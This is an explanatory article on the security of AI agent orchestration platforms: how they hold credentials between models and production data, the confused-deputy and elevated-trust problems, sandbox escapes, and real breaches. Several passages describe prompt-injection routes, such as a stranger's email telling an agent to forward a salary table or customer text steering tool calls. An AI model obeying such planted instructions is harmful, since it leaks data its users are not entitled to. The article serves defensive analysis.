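# AI agent orchestration platforms: the trust they hold between enterprise models and production data, and its security consequences

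## What an agent orchestration platform does

An agent orchestration platform is software that connects AI models to tools and data, runs multi-step tasks, and stores the passwords and keys those tasks need. Companies use these platforms to build AI agents, in which a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) chooses actions, such as looking up an order or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. Well-known platforms include n8n, Langflow, Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

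The platform sits between a company's models and its production data, the live records the business runs on. Prompts, answers and the database records that the answers draw on all pass through it. Anyone who controls the platform can therefore read this traffic and often change it. This is true however well the model behaves, so a company that chooses its model carefully can still lose customer records through the platform.

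### Why a model needs other software to act

A language model turns input text into output text. It cannot open a database or send an email, and it has no logins for those systems. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on Claude, states that "the model never runs anything on its own".

A model can produce text in an agreed format that names an operation and fills in the details. Along with the prompt, the developer sends a list of available tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary English and the inputs it takes. If the list includes a tool named "look up order" that takes an order number, the model can respond to a customer's question with a short structured message such as "look up order, 48213". This message is a tool call. It has no effect until another program reads it, runs the lookup and returns the result.

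OpenAI's developer documentation divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends a prompt and a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs the matching code on its own side, sends the output back to the model, and receives either a final answer or another tool call. Anthropic presents the same procedure as a loop. On each pass, the application resends the original messages along with the model's earlier tool call and the result, so the application holds the complete conversation. The model receives the tool's description and whatever result the application returns, but not the code behind the tool, and it has no separate access to the database to check that the result is genuine.

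The exceptions are a few tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, including web search and a sandbox for executing code. The customer's application only reads the results of these tools. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to code that customers run themselves, and a lookup in a company's own order database would normally work this way.

A programmer can write the agent loop in a few dozen lines. It takes more work to keep track of passwords, prompts and failed attempts across ten workflows and twenty connected systems, and a platform provides ready-made tools for this.

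### The parts of a platform

Products divide the job differently and use different names, but seven parts recur.

The workflow engine determines which step runs next and when to stop. In some workflows the author sets every step in advance and the model only supplies text, while in others the model chooses the order of the steps. In n8n, where users draw workflows as connected boxes, the author attaches a chat model and tools to an agent box, and then "the agent decides which tools to call", according to n8n's *AI Agent* page. In *The Road to Agentic AI*, a study from the security firm Trend Micro, Ciancaglini, Balduzzi and colleagues wrote that most planning components depended on workflows that developers had hard-coded, and they expected models to take over more of the planning.

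A prompt template is fixed text with blanks, such as "You answer questions for an online shop. The customer wrote: [message]". The platform fills in the customer's message at run time. The model receives the company's text, the customer's text and the tool descriptions in a single stream. OpenAI inserts the tool descriptions into the standing instructions at the top.

A tool connector contains the code for a particular outside system, such as a database, mailbox, or chat service. It translates the model's tool call into a query or request that the system accepts.

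The credential store keeps the keys, passwords and access tokens that the connectors need. n8n's *Set a custom encryption key*, for example, describes how n8n generates a random key on first launch, saves it in its own folder, and uses it to encrypt every credential before saving it to the database. This protects the credentials if someone copies only the database, but not if someone controls the running platform, which has to decrypt each credential to use it. In *Weird Machine Compositors*, Cohen and Fogel (2026), who work for the security firm Pillar Security, list cloud keys, database passwords, access tokens and AI providers' keys among the credentials n8n stores.

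Memory carries information from one step or conversation to another. Ciancaglini and colleagues separate short-term memory, which covers a single session or user, from long-term memory, which serves the whole application. Long-term memory is often a vector store, a database that finds passages by similarity of meaning. n8n offers a memory component that lets an agent hold a conversation over several messages, but the memory does not persist between sessions.

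Logs record errors, usage and debugging messages, and companies use them for billing and for fixing faults. A log detailed enough to show why a workflow failed will usually also contain the prompts and database results, so it can become a second copy of the sensitive data.

The model gateway, or router, receives model requests at one address and forwards each to one of several providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gateway authenticates the caller, picks a provider account, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, relays the response and records the usage. A company can then switch providers by changing a setting, and its developers never handle the providers' keys. Some platforms contain a gateway, while others send their requests through a separate one.

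### A refund request, step by step

A hypothetical online shop uses a platform to answer customers' questions about refunds. Its tools are ordinary, and OpenAI's documentation lists account lookups and refunds for lost orders as examples of what a developer might give a model. "Plain text" below means text that the platform can read in unencrypted form.

1. A customer fills in the shop's contact form: order 48213 arrived broken, can she have her money back? The platform receives her message, name and email address in plain text. The form is open to the public, so she presents no credential and the platform uses none.

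2. The platform builds the prompt. It takes the template, pastes in the message, adds any earlier correspondence from memory and attaches the list of tools. All of this is plain text. If the memory sits in a separate database, the platform logs in there with that database's password.

3. The platform sends the prompt to the model, using the model provider's key. If the shop has a gateway, the platform presents a key that the gateway issued, and the gateway substitutes the provider's key before forwarding the request. The prompt is in plain text at the platform and again at the gateway.

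4. The model returns a tool call: look up order 48213. The platform reads it in plain text, as it must in order to act on it. The call comes back over the connection that the platform already opened, so this step needs no new credential.

5. The platform queries the production database. The connector fetches the database password from the credential store, logs in and runs the query. In plain text the platform now holds the password, the query and the record that comes back, with the customer's address, the goods and the price she paid.

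6. The platform adds the record to the conversation and sends everything to the model again, with the same key as before. The model drafts a reply saying that the order qualifies for a refund and how the customer can claim it. The platform holds the entire conversation and the draft in plain text.

7. The platform emails the reply. It uses an access token for the shop's mail service and handles the final wording and the recipient's address in plain text. It then writes an entry to the log.

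Neither the customer nor the model ever had the database password. The database recorded a login by the platform, but that record did not identify the customer or show why the platform requested order 48213.

In the fourth step, the model supplied an order number it had taken from the customer's message. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in details that the application already knows. In its refund example, the order number is known from an earlier menu, so the code should pass it along instead of having the model supply it. OpenAI gives this as advice on reliability, but it also has a security benefit, because a number that comes from the shop's own code does not depend on what a stranger typed into a form.

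### Security terms, applied to the refund

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether the requester may do what it asks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates the two because they fail in different ways: an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request made on somebody's behalf. In the refund workflow, the database authenticates the platform by its password and then allows anything that account is permitted to do. Whether this customer is entitled to see this order is a question of authorisation. The database lacks the information to answer it, so any such check has to happen in the platform.

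An access token is a string of characters that stands in for a password. A service issues one after a login or an approval, often with an expiry date and a limited list of permitted actions, such as sending mail but not reading it. The usual kind works for anyone who presents it, so a thief can do whatever the owner could do with it until it expires or someone cancels it.

Transport layer security (TLS), the standard method of encrypting connections and the source of the padlock in a web browser, protects data only between two endpoints. When a gateway sits between an application and a model provider, Xie and colleagues explain, the application's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a separate encrypted connection to the provider. Inside the gateway, the prompts, tool calls, tool results and any credentials in the traffic are in plain text. Xie and colleagues stress that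 this is the intended behaviour of such a service. The platform as a whole must also be able to read prompts and tool calls, because it could not otherwise build or execute them.

Remote code execution means that an attacker can run commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. Security professionals rank it among the worst outcomes because those commands have whatever access the compromised program had, which on an orchestration platform can include the credential store. "Unauthenticated" remote code execution means that the attacker did not need an account.

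A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is the public identifier of a software vulnerability and contains the year and a serial number. CVE-2026-21858, for example, is a flaw in n8n that the company fixed in version 1.121.0, according to the internet-scanning firm Censys. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's general severity from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 and above count as critical. The score does not cover whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. For that, defenders consult the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains.

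### Types of product

Visual builders let people assemble agents by placing boxes for the model, the prompt and the tools on a canvas and joining them with lines. Langflow, Flowise and n8n work this way, and the University of Georgia's *Langflow flaw* describes them as central to the rapid prototyping that companies took up in 2025, when many let their development teams experiment freely. A company can run any of the three on its own servers, but it then has to install updates, set up logins and decide whether the machine is reachable from the internet.

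Salesforce Agentforce, Microsoft Copilot Studio and ServiceNow's agent tools are parts of larger business products. Salesforce holds customer records, Microsoft's office software holds a company's mail and documents, and ServiceNow holds IT requests and the procedures for handling them. An agent built in one of these products is therefore built where production data is already stored, and the vendor operates most of the infrastructure. In the refund example, a shop that already kept its orders in Salesforce could skip much of the work of connecting a database.

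LiteLLM describes its product as a self-hosted model gateway that offers more than 100 model providers through one interface, with spending limits and "virtual keys" that the gateway issues in place of the providers' own. It also includes a gateway for tools, so the categories of model gateway and orchestration platform overlap. Developers can also skip these products and build on code libraries such as LangGraph, but they are then in effect writing their own platform and have to arrange credential storage and logs themselves.

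### The Model Context Protocol

Connecting models to tools long required a separate connector for every pairing of application and tool, so ten applications and fifty tools could need five hundred connectors. If they all follow a common standard, each application and each tool needs only one piece of software, for a total of sixty. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) reports that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) achieves this reduction from M×N integrations to M+N in practice. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and it is now a Linux Foundation project (*The Cost of Saying Hello*, 2026). Agent2Agent, a separate protocol that Google announced in 2025, lets one agent delegate tasks to another.

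The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles: server, host and client. A server exposes tools and data. A host is the application that runs the model's side of the exchange and creates a client for each server it connects to. In the refund workflow, the platform would be the host, and a small server in front of the order database would offer the lookup tool. That server, rather than the platform, might then store the database password.

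Under the protocol's design principles, a server receives only the context it needs and cannot see into other servers. The host keeps the full conversation history, handles users' authorisation decisions and enforces the security policies. This is sensible protection against a server that tries to collect more data than it needs, but it also gives the platform, as host, the complete record and most of the responsibility for security.

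Servers also call for some caution. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites the specification's warning that tools "represent arbitrary code execution", and adds that a server on a user's own computer runs with that user's permissions. The July 2026 version of the protocol tightened several authorisation rules. It also requires each web request to name the tool in a header, so that a gateway can route or refuse the request without opening the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

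The best public evidence on what people connect this way comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,436 public agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The study sorts them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of usage over that period.

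Stein measures usage by downloads, which are available for 3,854 servers, but a download does not prove that an agent ever called the tool. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools in the sample and 90% of the downloads. The count would also miss a shop's private connector to its own order database, so the study is stronger evidence about programmers' agents than about customer service agents.

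### How many companies use them

Official statistics do not yet count orchestration platforms separately. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of US businesses using AI of any kind at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the same bureau, found that 18% of firms were using AI in at least one business function around the turn of the year. Weighted by employment, the figure was higher, at 32%, because large firms use AI more. These figures are rough upper limits on agent use among US firms, because they include every business that runs agents and many that have only a chatbot.

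Figures for particular products are larger but less reliable. Cohen and Fogel put n8n's use at over 230,000 organisations and downloads of its packaged software at nearly 200 million. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the level at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so download totals are a better measure of growth than of the number of users.

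Censys (2026) scanned the public internet for 43 AI tools. In July 2026 it found them at more than 294,000 internet addresses, up from about 183,000 the previous October. Langflow's presence grew by 169% over the same period and LiteLLM's by 97%. Censys sells this kind of monitoring, but its count does not rely on what vendors report about their own products. The scan misses platforms that companies keep inside their own networks, as careful companies would, and it does not distinguish production systems from personal projects.

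## How much authority the platform holds

In the refund workflow, a customer with no login sent a message, and a program that had the shop's database password acted on it. Elevated trust is the difference between what the customer is allowed to do and what the program can do.

Treat a permission as one operation on one thing, such as "read order 48213" or "send mail from the support address". Each stored credential *c* grants a set of permissions, *P(c)*. The platform's authority, *A*, is the union of those sets, meaning every permission that at least one credential grants:

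*A = P(c₁) ∪ P(c₂) ∪ … ∪ P(cₙ)*

If *U* is the set of permissions the user has in her own right, the platform's elevated trust with respect to her is whatever remains of *A* after removing *U*:

*E = A − U*

The same subtraction works for a workflow, with *U* replaced by the permissions of the credentials that the workflow uses.

Elevated trust therefore depends on whom the platform is serving. It is empty for an administrator who already has every permission, and it is nearly all of *A* for a stranger filling in a public form. The number of credentials is a poor measure of its size, since one administrator's key to a cloud account can grant more authority than eleven read-only logins.

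The union of permissions understates the danger because permissions can be combined. A program that can read orders and send mail to any address can mail the order table to a stranger, although neither permission looks alarming alone. Surapani and colleagues say the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents are setting "aggregation bounds", which limit this kind of accumulation, and checking each action as it runs.

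### Twelve credentials, two of them needed

Suppose the shop's platform stores the model provider's key, which every workflow shares, and 12 credentials for business systems. The refund workflow needs two of the 12, the order database password and the mail token. Workflows that other departments built use the other ten, which give access to payments, accounting, payroll, the warehouse, document storage, staff chat, advertising, customer records, the source code and the cloud account.

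An attacker who controls only the refund workflow can read whatever the database login can read, which is every order unless the shop has restricted that login. The attacker can also send mail in the shop's name. Both abilities go far beyond the customer's own rights, so there would be elevated trust here even without the other ten credentials. But the attacker can't reach payroll, because nothing in the workflow connects to it.

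An attacker who takes over the account of an employee who can edit workflows can build new ones with any credential the employee can use, including those colleagues have shared. According to n8n's *Share credentials securely*, people who receive a shared credential can run and publish workflows with it but cannot see its details.

The process is the running program that holds all 12. Control of it removes both limits.

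| What the attacker controls | Business credentials in reach | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| The refund workflow | 2 | Read orders and send mail as the shop |
| An employee's account with the use of 5 credentials | 5 | Use all five through new workflows, without seeing the passwords |
| The process | 12 | Use all twelve and the model provider's key, and copy them for use elsewhere |

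Even after the company has expelled the attacker and repaired the platform, the stolen passwords still work until somebody replaces each one in the system that issued it.

### Why taking the platform yields the union

The argument has four premises:

1. A model's tool calls need an executor.
2. The executor needs usable credentials at the moment of the call.
3. One platform serves many workflows.
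4. Whoever controls the process can use whatever it can decrypt.

If all four hold, whoever takes over the platform gets the permissions of every credential it stores. They are not equally firm, however.

A model only produces text, so another program must carry out its actions. The shop can choose which program does this. If a Model Context Protocol server in front of the order database keeps the password, the platform holds one fewer credential, but the shop has another program to defend.

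Credentials are just as necessary for any system that checks who is calling, but the need is narrower than common practice suggests. The executor needs a credential during the call, but not one that works for a year or gives access to the whole database. *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* (Tricot, 2026) describes how Airbyte, whose software copies data between business systems, replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived, narrowly scoped ones after an attacker reached some of the credentials its customers had stored.

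Moving credentials to an outside vault does not remove the platform's access to them. n8n's *Use external secret stores* lists six vault products from which n8n can draw credentials, but n8n still has to obtain the secret in usable form to log in to the database. An attacker in control of the n8n process could presumably ask the vault for anything n8n is allowed to ask for.

Companies run many workflows on one platform mostly for economic reasons. A company could install twelve copies of the platform with one credential each, so that an attacker who took over one copy would get only one credential. But it would then have twelve installations to update, and it would lose much of the reason for having a platform. Hosted services serve many companies from shared infrastructure, so the platform's combined access can extend across customers as well as departments. *Security Disclosure* (Allam,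 2026) reports that in November 2026 an attacker gained access to the environment variables of some customer organisations of Trigger.dev, a hosted service for running workflows and agents. Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers often keep keys in them.

The remaining premise, about decryption, is nearly a tautology as worded, since an attacker who controls a program can run its decryption routine. But how much one process can decrypt depends on the design. When a company spreads the work over several worker processes, n8n requires every worker to have the single key that encrypts all the credentials, so each added worker is another place from which an attacker could steal it.

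A November 2026 breach at the password manager 1Password shows that other designs exist. David (2026), in *1Password Breach*, cites the company's own account that an attacker took over an employee's GitHub account, copied private source code and pushed malicious code to backend services. The attacker downloaded some customers' names, email addresses and account records, and some invitation and recovery tokens, but did not reach the customers' vaults or the keys protecting them. David credits the product's "zero-knowledge" design, in which the company's servers store vaults they cannot decrypt.

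An orchestration platform cannot simply work like a password manager, which can wait for its owner to unlock it. The refund workflow has to log in to the order database at three in the morning with nobody present, so some program on the shop's side must be able to decrypt the password on its own.

An attacker who takes over a process gains the permissions of the credentials that process can decrypt. These include the permissions of every credential on the platform only if one process can decrypt them all. Tool use requires an executor with credentials, but designers can choose how many workflows share an installation and how many credentials share a key. Most remedies target those choices.

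### How often code and keys share a process

In a September 2026 paper, Cohen and Fogel of Pillar Security found that orchestration platforms commonly keep the workflow runtime, the credential store and the expression engine in a single process or trust domain.

An expression is a short piece of code that a workflow author types into a field, for example to put the customer's name at the top of an email. Because many people can write expressions, the expression engine runs them in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep the code from doing anything beyond such tasks. Code that escapes the sandbox is in the same process as the keys. Several research teams escaped n8n's sandbox during the winter of 2025–26. Escaped code there could read the encryption key and decrypt every stored credential.

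Cohen and Fogel compare n8n with four other automation products. Apache Airflow schedules data-processing jobs, GitHub Actions builds and tests software, companies use Retool to make internal applications, and Zapier connects web services.

| Platform | How it confines authors' code | Where the credentials are |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | Rewrites the code before running it | Same process |
| Airflow | Blocks a list of forbidden attributes | Same process, with the encryption key |
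| GitHub Actions | No sandbox | Environment variables |
| Retool | Sandbox inside the process | Same process, with the encryption key |
| Zapier | Separate environment on Amazon's Lambda service | Environment shared across an account |

Three of the five products compared put code and keys in one process, so the arrangement is common but not universal. Zapier did not, and Cohen and Fogel call it a partial counterexample. In 2022, a researcher at the security firm Zenity found a way across Zapier's boundaries without breaking the isolation itself, by exploiting the single environment that everyone in an account shared. Zapier then gave each user a separate environment. Cohen and Fogel tested only n8n in depth, and their firm works in AI security, so their findings on the other products deserve less confidence.

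Two of the rows also need updating from the vendors' own documents. Retool's *Code Executor Sandbox Escape* confirms that an escape could expose the encryption key, but only in self-hosted installations that lacked a separate container for running code, and only to a logged-in user who could edit workflows or create resources. Retool's *Code executor changes in self-hosted 3.251 and later* explains that, from version 3.251, workflows will not run without that container. This is in tension with Cohen and Fogel's statement that no major orchestration platform has adopted process-level isolation for expressions. Retool's container comes close, since it isolates workflow code, though not necessarily every expression.

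n8n has changed too. Since version 2.35.0 (1.123.73 in the older series), n8n's *Expression engine* states, the server by default evaluates expressions in a V8 isolate, a walled-off instance of the JavaScript engine that Google built for Chrome. This is a stronger barrier than rewriting code and hoping to have caught everything. n8n describes the isolate as a sandbox rather than a separate process, however, so code that broke out of it might still land beside the key. Older installations do not have even this protection. The US National Vulnerability Database, in NVD's *CVE-2026-65591 Detail*, describes a flaw that let anyone able to edit workflows run code as the n8n process, in versions where the unisolated engine was still the default.

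The shared process has been a common design, and two vendors have moved away from it to different degrees. Retool announced its change in July 2025, but Cohen and Fogel found n8n still using its old sandbox in March 2026. Isolating the expression engine closes one route to the credentials, but the part of the platform that logs in to databases and mail services still needs them, and a flaw in that part would still expose them.

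### A platform with nothing but its users' tokens

Some platforms appear to fall outside the definition. For example, a platform might have no permissions of its own, but store an access token for each of a company's 500 employees, who have all connected their personal mailboxes. When it works for Alice, it uses her token, so it never does anything for her that she could not do herself.

In normal operation that is an improvement, because if someone tricks the workflow while it is serving Alice, the damage is limited to Alice's mailbox. But the formula includes everything the platform stores, regardless of who owns it. *A* is the union of 500 people's permissions, *U* is Alice's share, and elevated trust with respect to Alice is the other 499 mailboxes. An attacker who controls a process that can decrypt every token can read all 500 mailboxes.

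n8n has begun to offer this arrangement. n8n's *End-user credentials* describes a preview feature in which a workflow runs with the connected account of the person who triggers it. The default is still a fixed credential, the same for everyone. With the new type, even administrators cannot view another person's connection, use it, or see the data it returned. These are useful protections against a nosy colleague. They are also rules that the n8n software enforces, and they would not bind an attacker who controlled that software and had the key to the stored tokens.

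The feature also does not help with the refund. A workflow that starts from a form can use end-user credentials only if the person filling in the form logs in to n8n. The shop's customer has no n8n account and no login to the order database that the platform could use. The workflow therefore has to look up the order with a fixed credential, which has access she lacks.

Attackers have already exploited stored customer access tokens. Salesloft, a sales software company, offers an AI chat agent called Drift that connects to customers' Salesforce accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, an attacker used access tokens associated with Drift to export large volumes of data from those accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Each token opened only one customer's Salesforce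 data, so the attack's reach depended on having many tokens.

The business intelligence service Klue suffered a similar breach in June 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, reported that at least five security companies had confirmed they were affected, again through access tokens for Salesforce. Their own security could not protect tokens that a supplier held for them. In both breaches the tokens belonged to organisations rather than individual employees, but breaching one supplier still exposed the tokens of several customers.

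### Older software with the same authority

The same arithmetic applies to systems that don't involve a model. Build servers, which turn source code into finished software, hold keys to a company's code and cloud accounts. Integration middleware, which moves records between business systems, holds logins for the systems at both ends. A secrets vault is built to hold credentials. One could fairly argue that an orchestration platform is one more system of a kind that security teams have guarded for decades.

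The objection is right about stored authority. Surapani and colleagues concede that "no individual principle here is new". The attack on Airbyte, which is integration middleware, exposed customers' credentials just as an attack on an agent platform would.

A build-server case from October 2026 involves Railway, a company that builds and hosts its customers' software. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker partly escaped the isolation around one build and found a credential that the build servers used. Railway had meant this credential only for finishing builds, but an internal system that scheduled builds accepted it as coming from a trusted client. Through that system, the attacker read records of other customers' builds, including some of their secrets. The attacker also obtained a copy of Railway's internal source code, which made it easier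 to find further weaknesses. Cooper and colleagues believe the goal was to steal AI providers' keys for resale.

As the Railway attack shows, a company that estimates its platform's authority from its own plans may estimate too low, because *P(c)* contains everything that other systems will accept from a credential, whatever its owner intended. The union is an upper limit on what an attacker gains, since not every break-in gives control of a process that can decrypt everything. Over about a day of access, the Railway attacker obtained and decrypted customer variables for at most 1.85% of the company's workspaces, or roughly 100,000. Airbyte and Trigger.dev also reported partial losses.

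Agents do change who can use the stored authority. Conventional middleware handling the refund form would take the order number from its field, look up that order and send a standard reply to the address on file. It would carry out those two operations in that sequence whatever a stranger typed into the form. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of agent security, explains that traditional software separates untrusted input from the logic that decides what happens next. Database interfaces, for instance, let a programmer mark the order number as data so that the database does not treat it as a command. In an agent, natural language is both input and control logic, so the customer's message can influence which tool the model calls and what details the call contains.

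Mostafavi goes too far in describing any untrusted text that an agent retrieves as arbitrary executable code. Text can lead a model only to the tools that the workflow offers. The refund agent has no payroll tool, so no message can make it read the payroll.

The exception is a tool that itself runs code. IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes a flaw in components that let flows and agents run Python code. The components were supposed to allow only approved operations, but an attacker who could provide input to a deployed flow or agent that used one could bypass the check and read AI providers' keys, database credentials and the encryption key from the server process. In that product, input to one workflow could expose the whole credential store.

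Leaving such tools aside, the refund workflow has four nested levels of authority, from narrowest to broadest: the steps its author wrote down, everything its tools can do, everything its two credentials permit, and the union of what all the platform's credentials permit. With conventional middleware, an outsider who doesn't break in is limited to the written steps. With an agent, the same outsider may be able to use anything the tools can do, just by writing to the contact form. In either case, an outsider who breaks into the platform's process can gain the full union.

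Surapani and colleagues contrast agents with conventional applications, which tie authorisation checks to an authenticated user, an object or a transaction. In an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents and details generated by the model come between the request and the action. The user who makes the request, the model that selects the action, the platform that holds the credential and the service that carries it out may be four separate parties. This separation can create the conditions for a confused deputy, a program led to use its authority for someone who lacks it.

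Among older systems, build servers come closest to an orchestration platform, because they run code that developers submit. GitHub Actions also had a problem with outside text ending up inside commands, which Cohen and Fogel describe as well understood by now. A developer can fix such a build script by passing the text as data, but there is no equally reliable way to mark a customer's text in a prompt so that the model reads it without following instructions in it.

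Testing also gives less assurance than it used to. Mostafavi points out that an agent's choices are probabilistic, so the same situation can produce different sequences of tool calls. The developer of a conventional job can list the operations in its code and request a database login that permits only those. With an agent, the developer has to allow for whatever the model might reasonably need, which tempts people to grant more access.

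How far this applies depends on how much the workflow's author leaves to the model. If the refund workflow always takes the order number from the form field, always sends the reply to the address on file, and uses the model only to word that reply, a hostile message can spoil the wording but cannot choose another order or recipient.

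## Why the trust is rarely an explicit decision

An author who lets the model choose which order to look up also determines how much of the order database a stranger can access by sending a message. The author may not have realized this and simply picked the setting that took the least work.

A company trusts the platform implicitly when it relies on the platform's messages or actions without checking them or recording a decision to rely on them. Elevated trust is the amount of authority the platform has, which the company can estimate by listing the platform's credentials. To find implicit trust, the company has to look at each place where a person or system acts on something the platform sent, and ask who decided this was acceptable and what would catch a mistake.

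Elevated trust and implicit trust can each exist without the other. Suppose a shop's platform can issue bank payments, which no support employee may do. The finance director has signed a document listing the kinds of payment it may make, and the bank holds each one until someone in finance confirms the amount and the payee. The platform has much elevated trust and almost no implicit trust. Suppose another company's platform stores only the model provider's key. An employee pastes in a supplier's contract that she is entitled to read, and her manager renews the contract based on the platform's summary, without opening the original. That platform has no access to business systems, yet the manager would act on its summary even if it were faulty or altered.

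### The confused deputy

A program can become a confused deputy when it has more authority than the person it serves and nobody checks how it uses the extra authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates the problem with a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory, where the statistics file was. The billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

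Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. The programmers could not have made the compiler refuse to write to that directory, because the directory's name did not exist when they wrote the code, and some users might have had good reason to write there. A rule protecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct until someone added the licence, and to notice the problem, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

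The compiler drew authority from two sources, the licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a way to switch between them, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

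Tymshare decided to trust the compiler to write statistics, but nobody decided that it could overwrite the billing file for any user who typed the file's name.

The same thing can happen on a platform whenever someone expands a credential's access. If the shop extends its order login to the whole customer table so that marketing can run a report, the refund workflow gains that access too, although nobody has edited it. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar expansion in tools, where an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email, files or payments without any new code. They recommend a new approval each time an agent gains access.

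### An employee asks for everyone's salary

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, restate the confused deputy for agents. They treat users, databases, files and the agent itself as points in a graph, and write *R* for the set of permitted connections. If the pair *(a, b)* is in *R*, then *a* may access *b*. A confused deputy occurs when the agent accesses a target on a user's behalf and

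*(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R*

The agent accesses a target that it has permission to access but the user does not. In the earlier notation for elevated trust, the target is in *E*, the part of the platform's authority that the user lacks.

In their example, an employee asks a company's agent to show her all employee salaries. She has logged in, so the platform has her identity. The model turns her request into a tool call. The platform logs in to the human resources database with its own account, which can read salaries because the agent also does administrative work. The database checks the password, confirms that this account may read the table and returns the rows. Nobody has broken in, and the employee may not have realised that her request was improper. An ordinary question can cause this failure, as can text that an attacker has planted in a document.

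The database can't distinguish the head of human resources from another user who asks the same question, because it receives the same account name, password and query from both. It therefore has to answer both or refuse both. Oracle's *About the End-User Security Context* describes this as the typical arrangement, in which an application connects through one shared, highly privileged account, whoever the end user is. HCL Software's *The three-tier application model* adds that the database also records all the activity as if it came from a single user.

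Siu and colleagues classify the failure as a breach of source authorisation, their rule that agents should take commands only from authorised sources. This fits awkwardly, because their formal test for the rule is whether the source has authenticated, and the employee has. Their rule on data isolation fits better, since the reply would give information from the database to someone without permission to have it. A platform that checks only whether the user has logged in would let this request through.

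The database could refuse a request if it received the user's identity. In *End to end identity propagation for Oracle Database Tools MCP Server*, a walkthrough by Oracle's A-Team engineers, three people send an agent the same prompt, and the agent runs the same query each time on a table of three expense claims. An employee gets her own claim, a manager gets the two that need his approval, and a finance user gets all three, along with the bank account numbers that the database masks for the others.

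Setting this up requires a directory entry for each user, a database rule that filters rows, and a policy that lets the connecting server obtain database tokens on users' behalf. The database still relies on that server to pass along the right name, but an administrator has to write the policy, which leaves a record of the decision to rely on the server.

### Who delegated the authority, and who wrote the text

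When a workflow involves only a user and an agent, it is easy to find where the authority went wrong. Real workflows involve more parties, which Surapani and colleagues sort into five layers of "principals", meaning entities whose identity, authority or accountability matters to a tool call.

| Layer | Principal | In the salary example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user or data subject | The employee who asks, and the colleagues whose pay is in the table |
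| 1 | Operator or deployer | The company, which configured the agent and issued its database account |
| 2 | Orchestrator agent | The model that interprets the request and chooses a tool |
| 3 | Sub-agents | Any helper agent it starts, for example to write the query |
| 4 | Tool endpoints | The human resources database |

Legitimate authority starts with the people in layer 0, and each handover should narrow it or leave it unchanged. In the salary example, authority grew because the employee's request reached the database with the company's permissions. The platform's software has no layer of its own. The company supplies the platform's credentials in layer 1, and the agent the platform runs is layer 2, so someone can diagram the whole hierarchy without asking whether to trust the software that connects the two.

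The layers describe authority. Surapani and colleagues warn against confusing authority with the movement of data, so they draw a separate graph for each. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to them. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. This content includes users' instructions, retrieved documents, stored memories and tool results.

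Tool endpoints belong in both the delegation graph and the provenance graph. A mailbox is a target in the delegation graph because an agent needs permission to open it. It is also a source in the provenance graph because the agent reads its text, which anyone may have written. The shop's order database has the same two roles if it contains delivery notes that customers typed at the checkout.

A proper check on a tool call uses both graphs. The delegation graph is enough to catch the salary request, because the employee has no authority over the table. But suppose the head of human resources asks the agent to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the salary table. She is allowed to read salaries and send mail, so the delegation graph shows nothing wrong. Only the provenance graph would show that the instruction came from a stranger.

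Companies seldom have a precise delegation graph. A user who writes "triage these tickets" gives the agent a goal, and the model infers the operations. Surapani and colleagues call this implicit delegation. The explicit alternative, which they call an authorisation envelope, is a machine-checkable document that lists the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time limit, and any further delegation allowed. The access scopes in common use are much less specific. A scope that permits reading files does not specify which files the task needs, who may receive the contents, or that the permission should end with the task.

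### How untrusted text gains authority

The provenance graph is often missing simply because the software discards the information. Pillar Security researchers Cohen and Fogel argue that most orchestration platforms do this as a workflow runs, and they call the result trust laundering. Each step gives its input the same trust as its own environment, so text from a stranger gains authority as it moves through the workflow.

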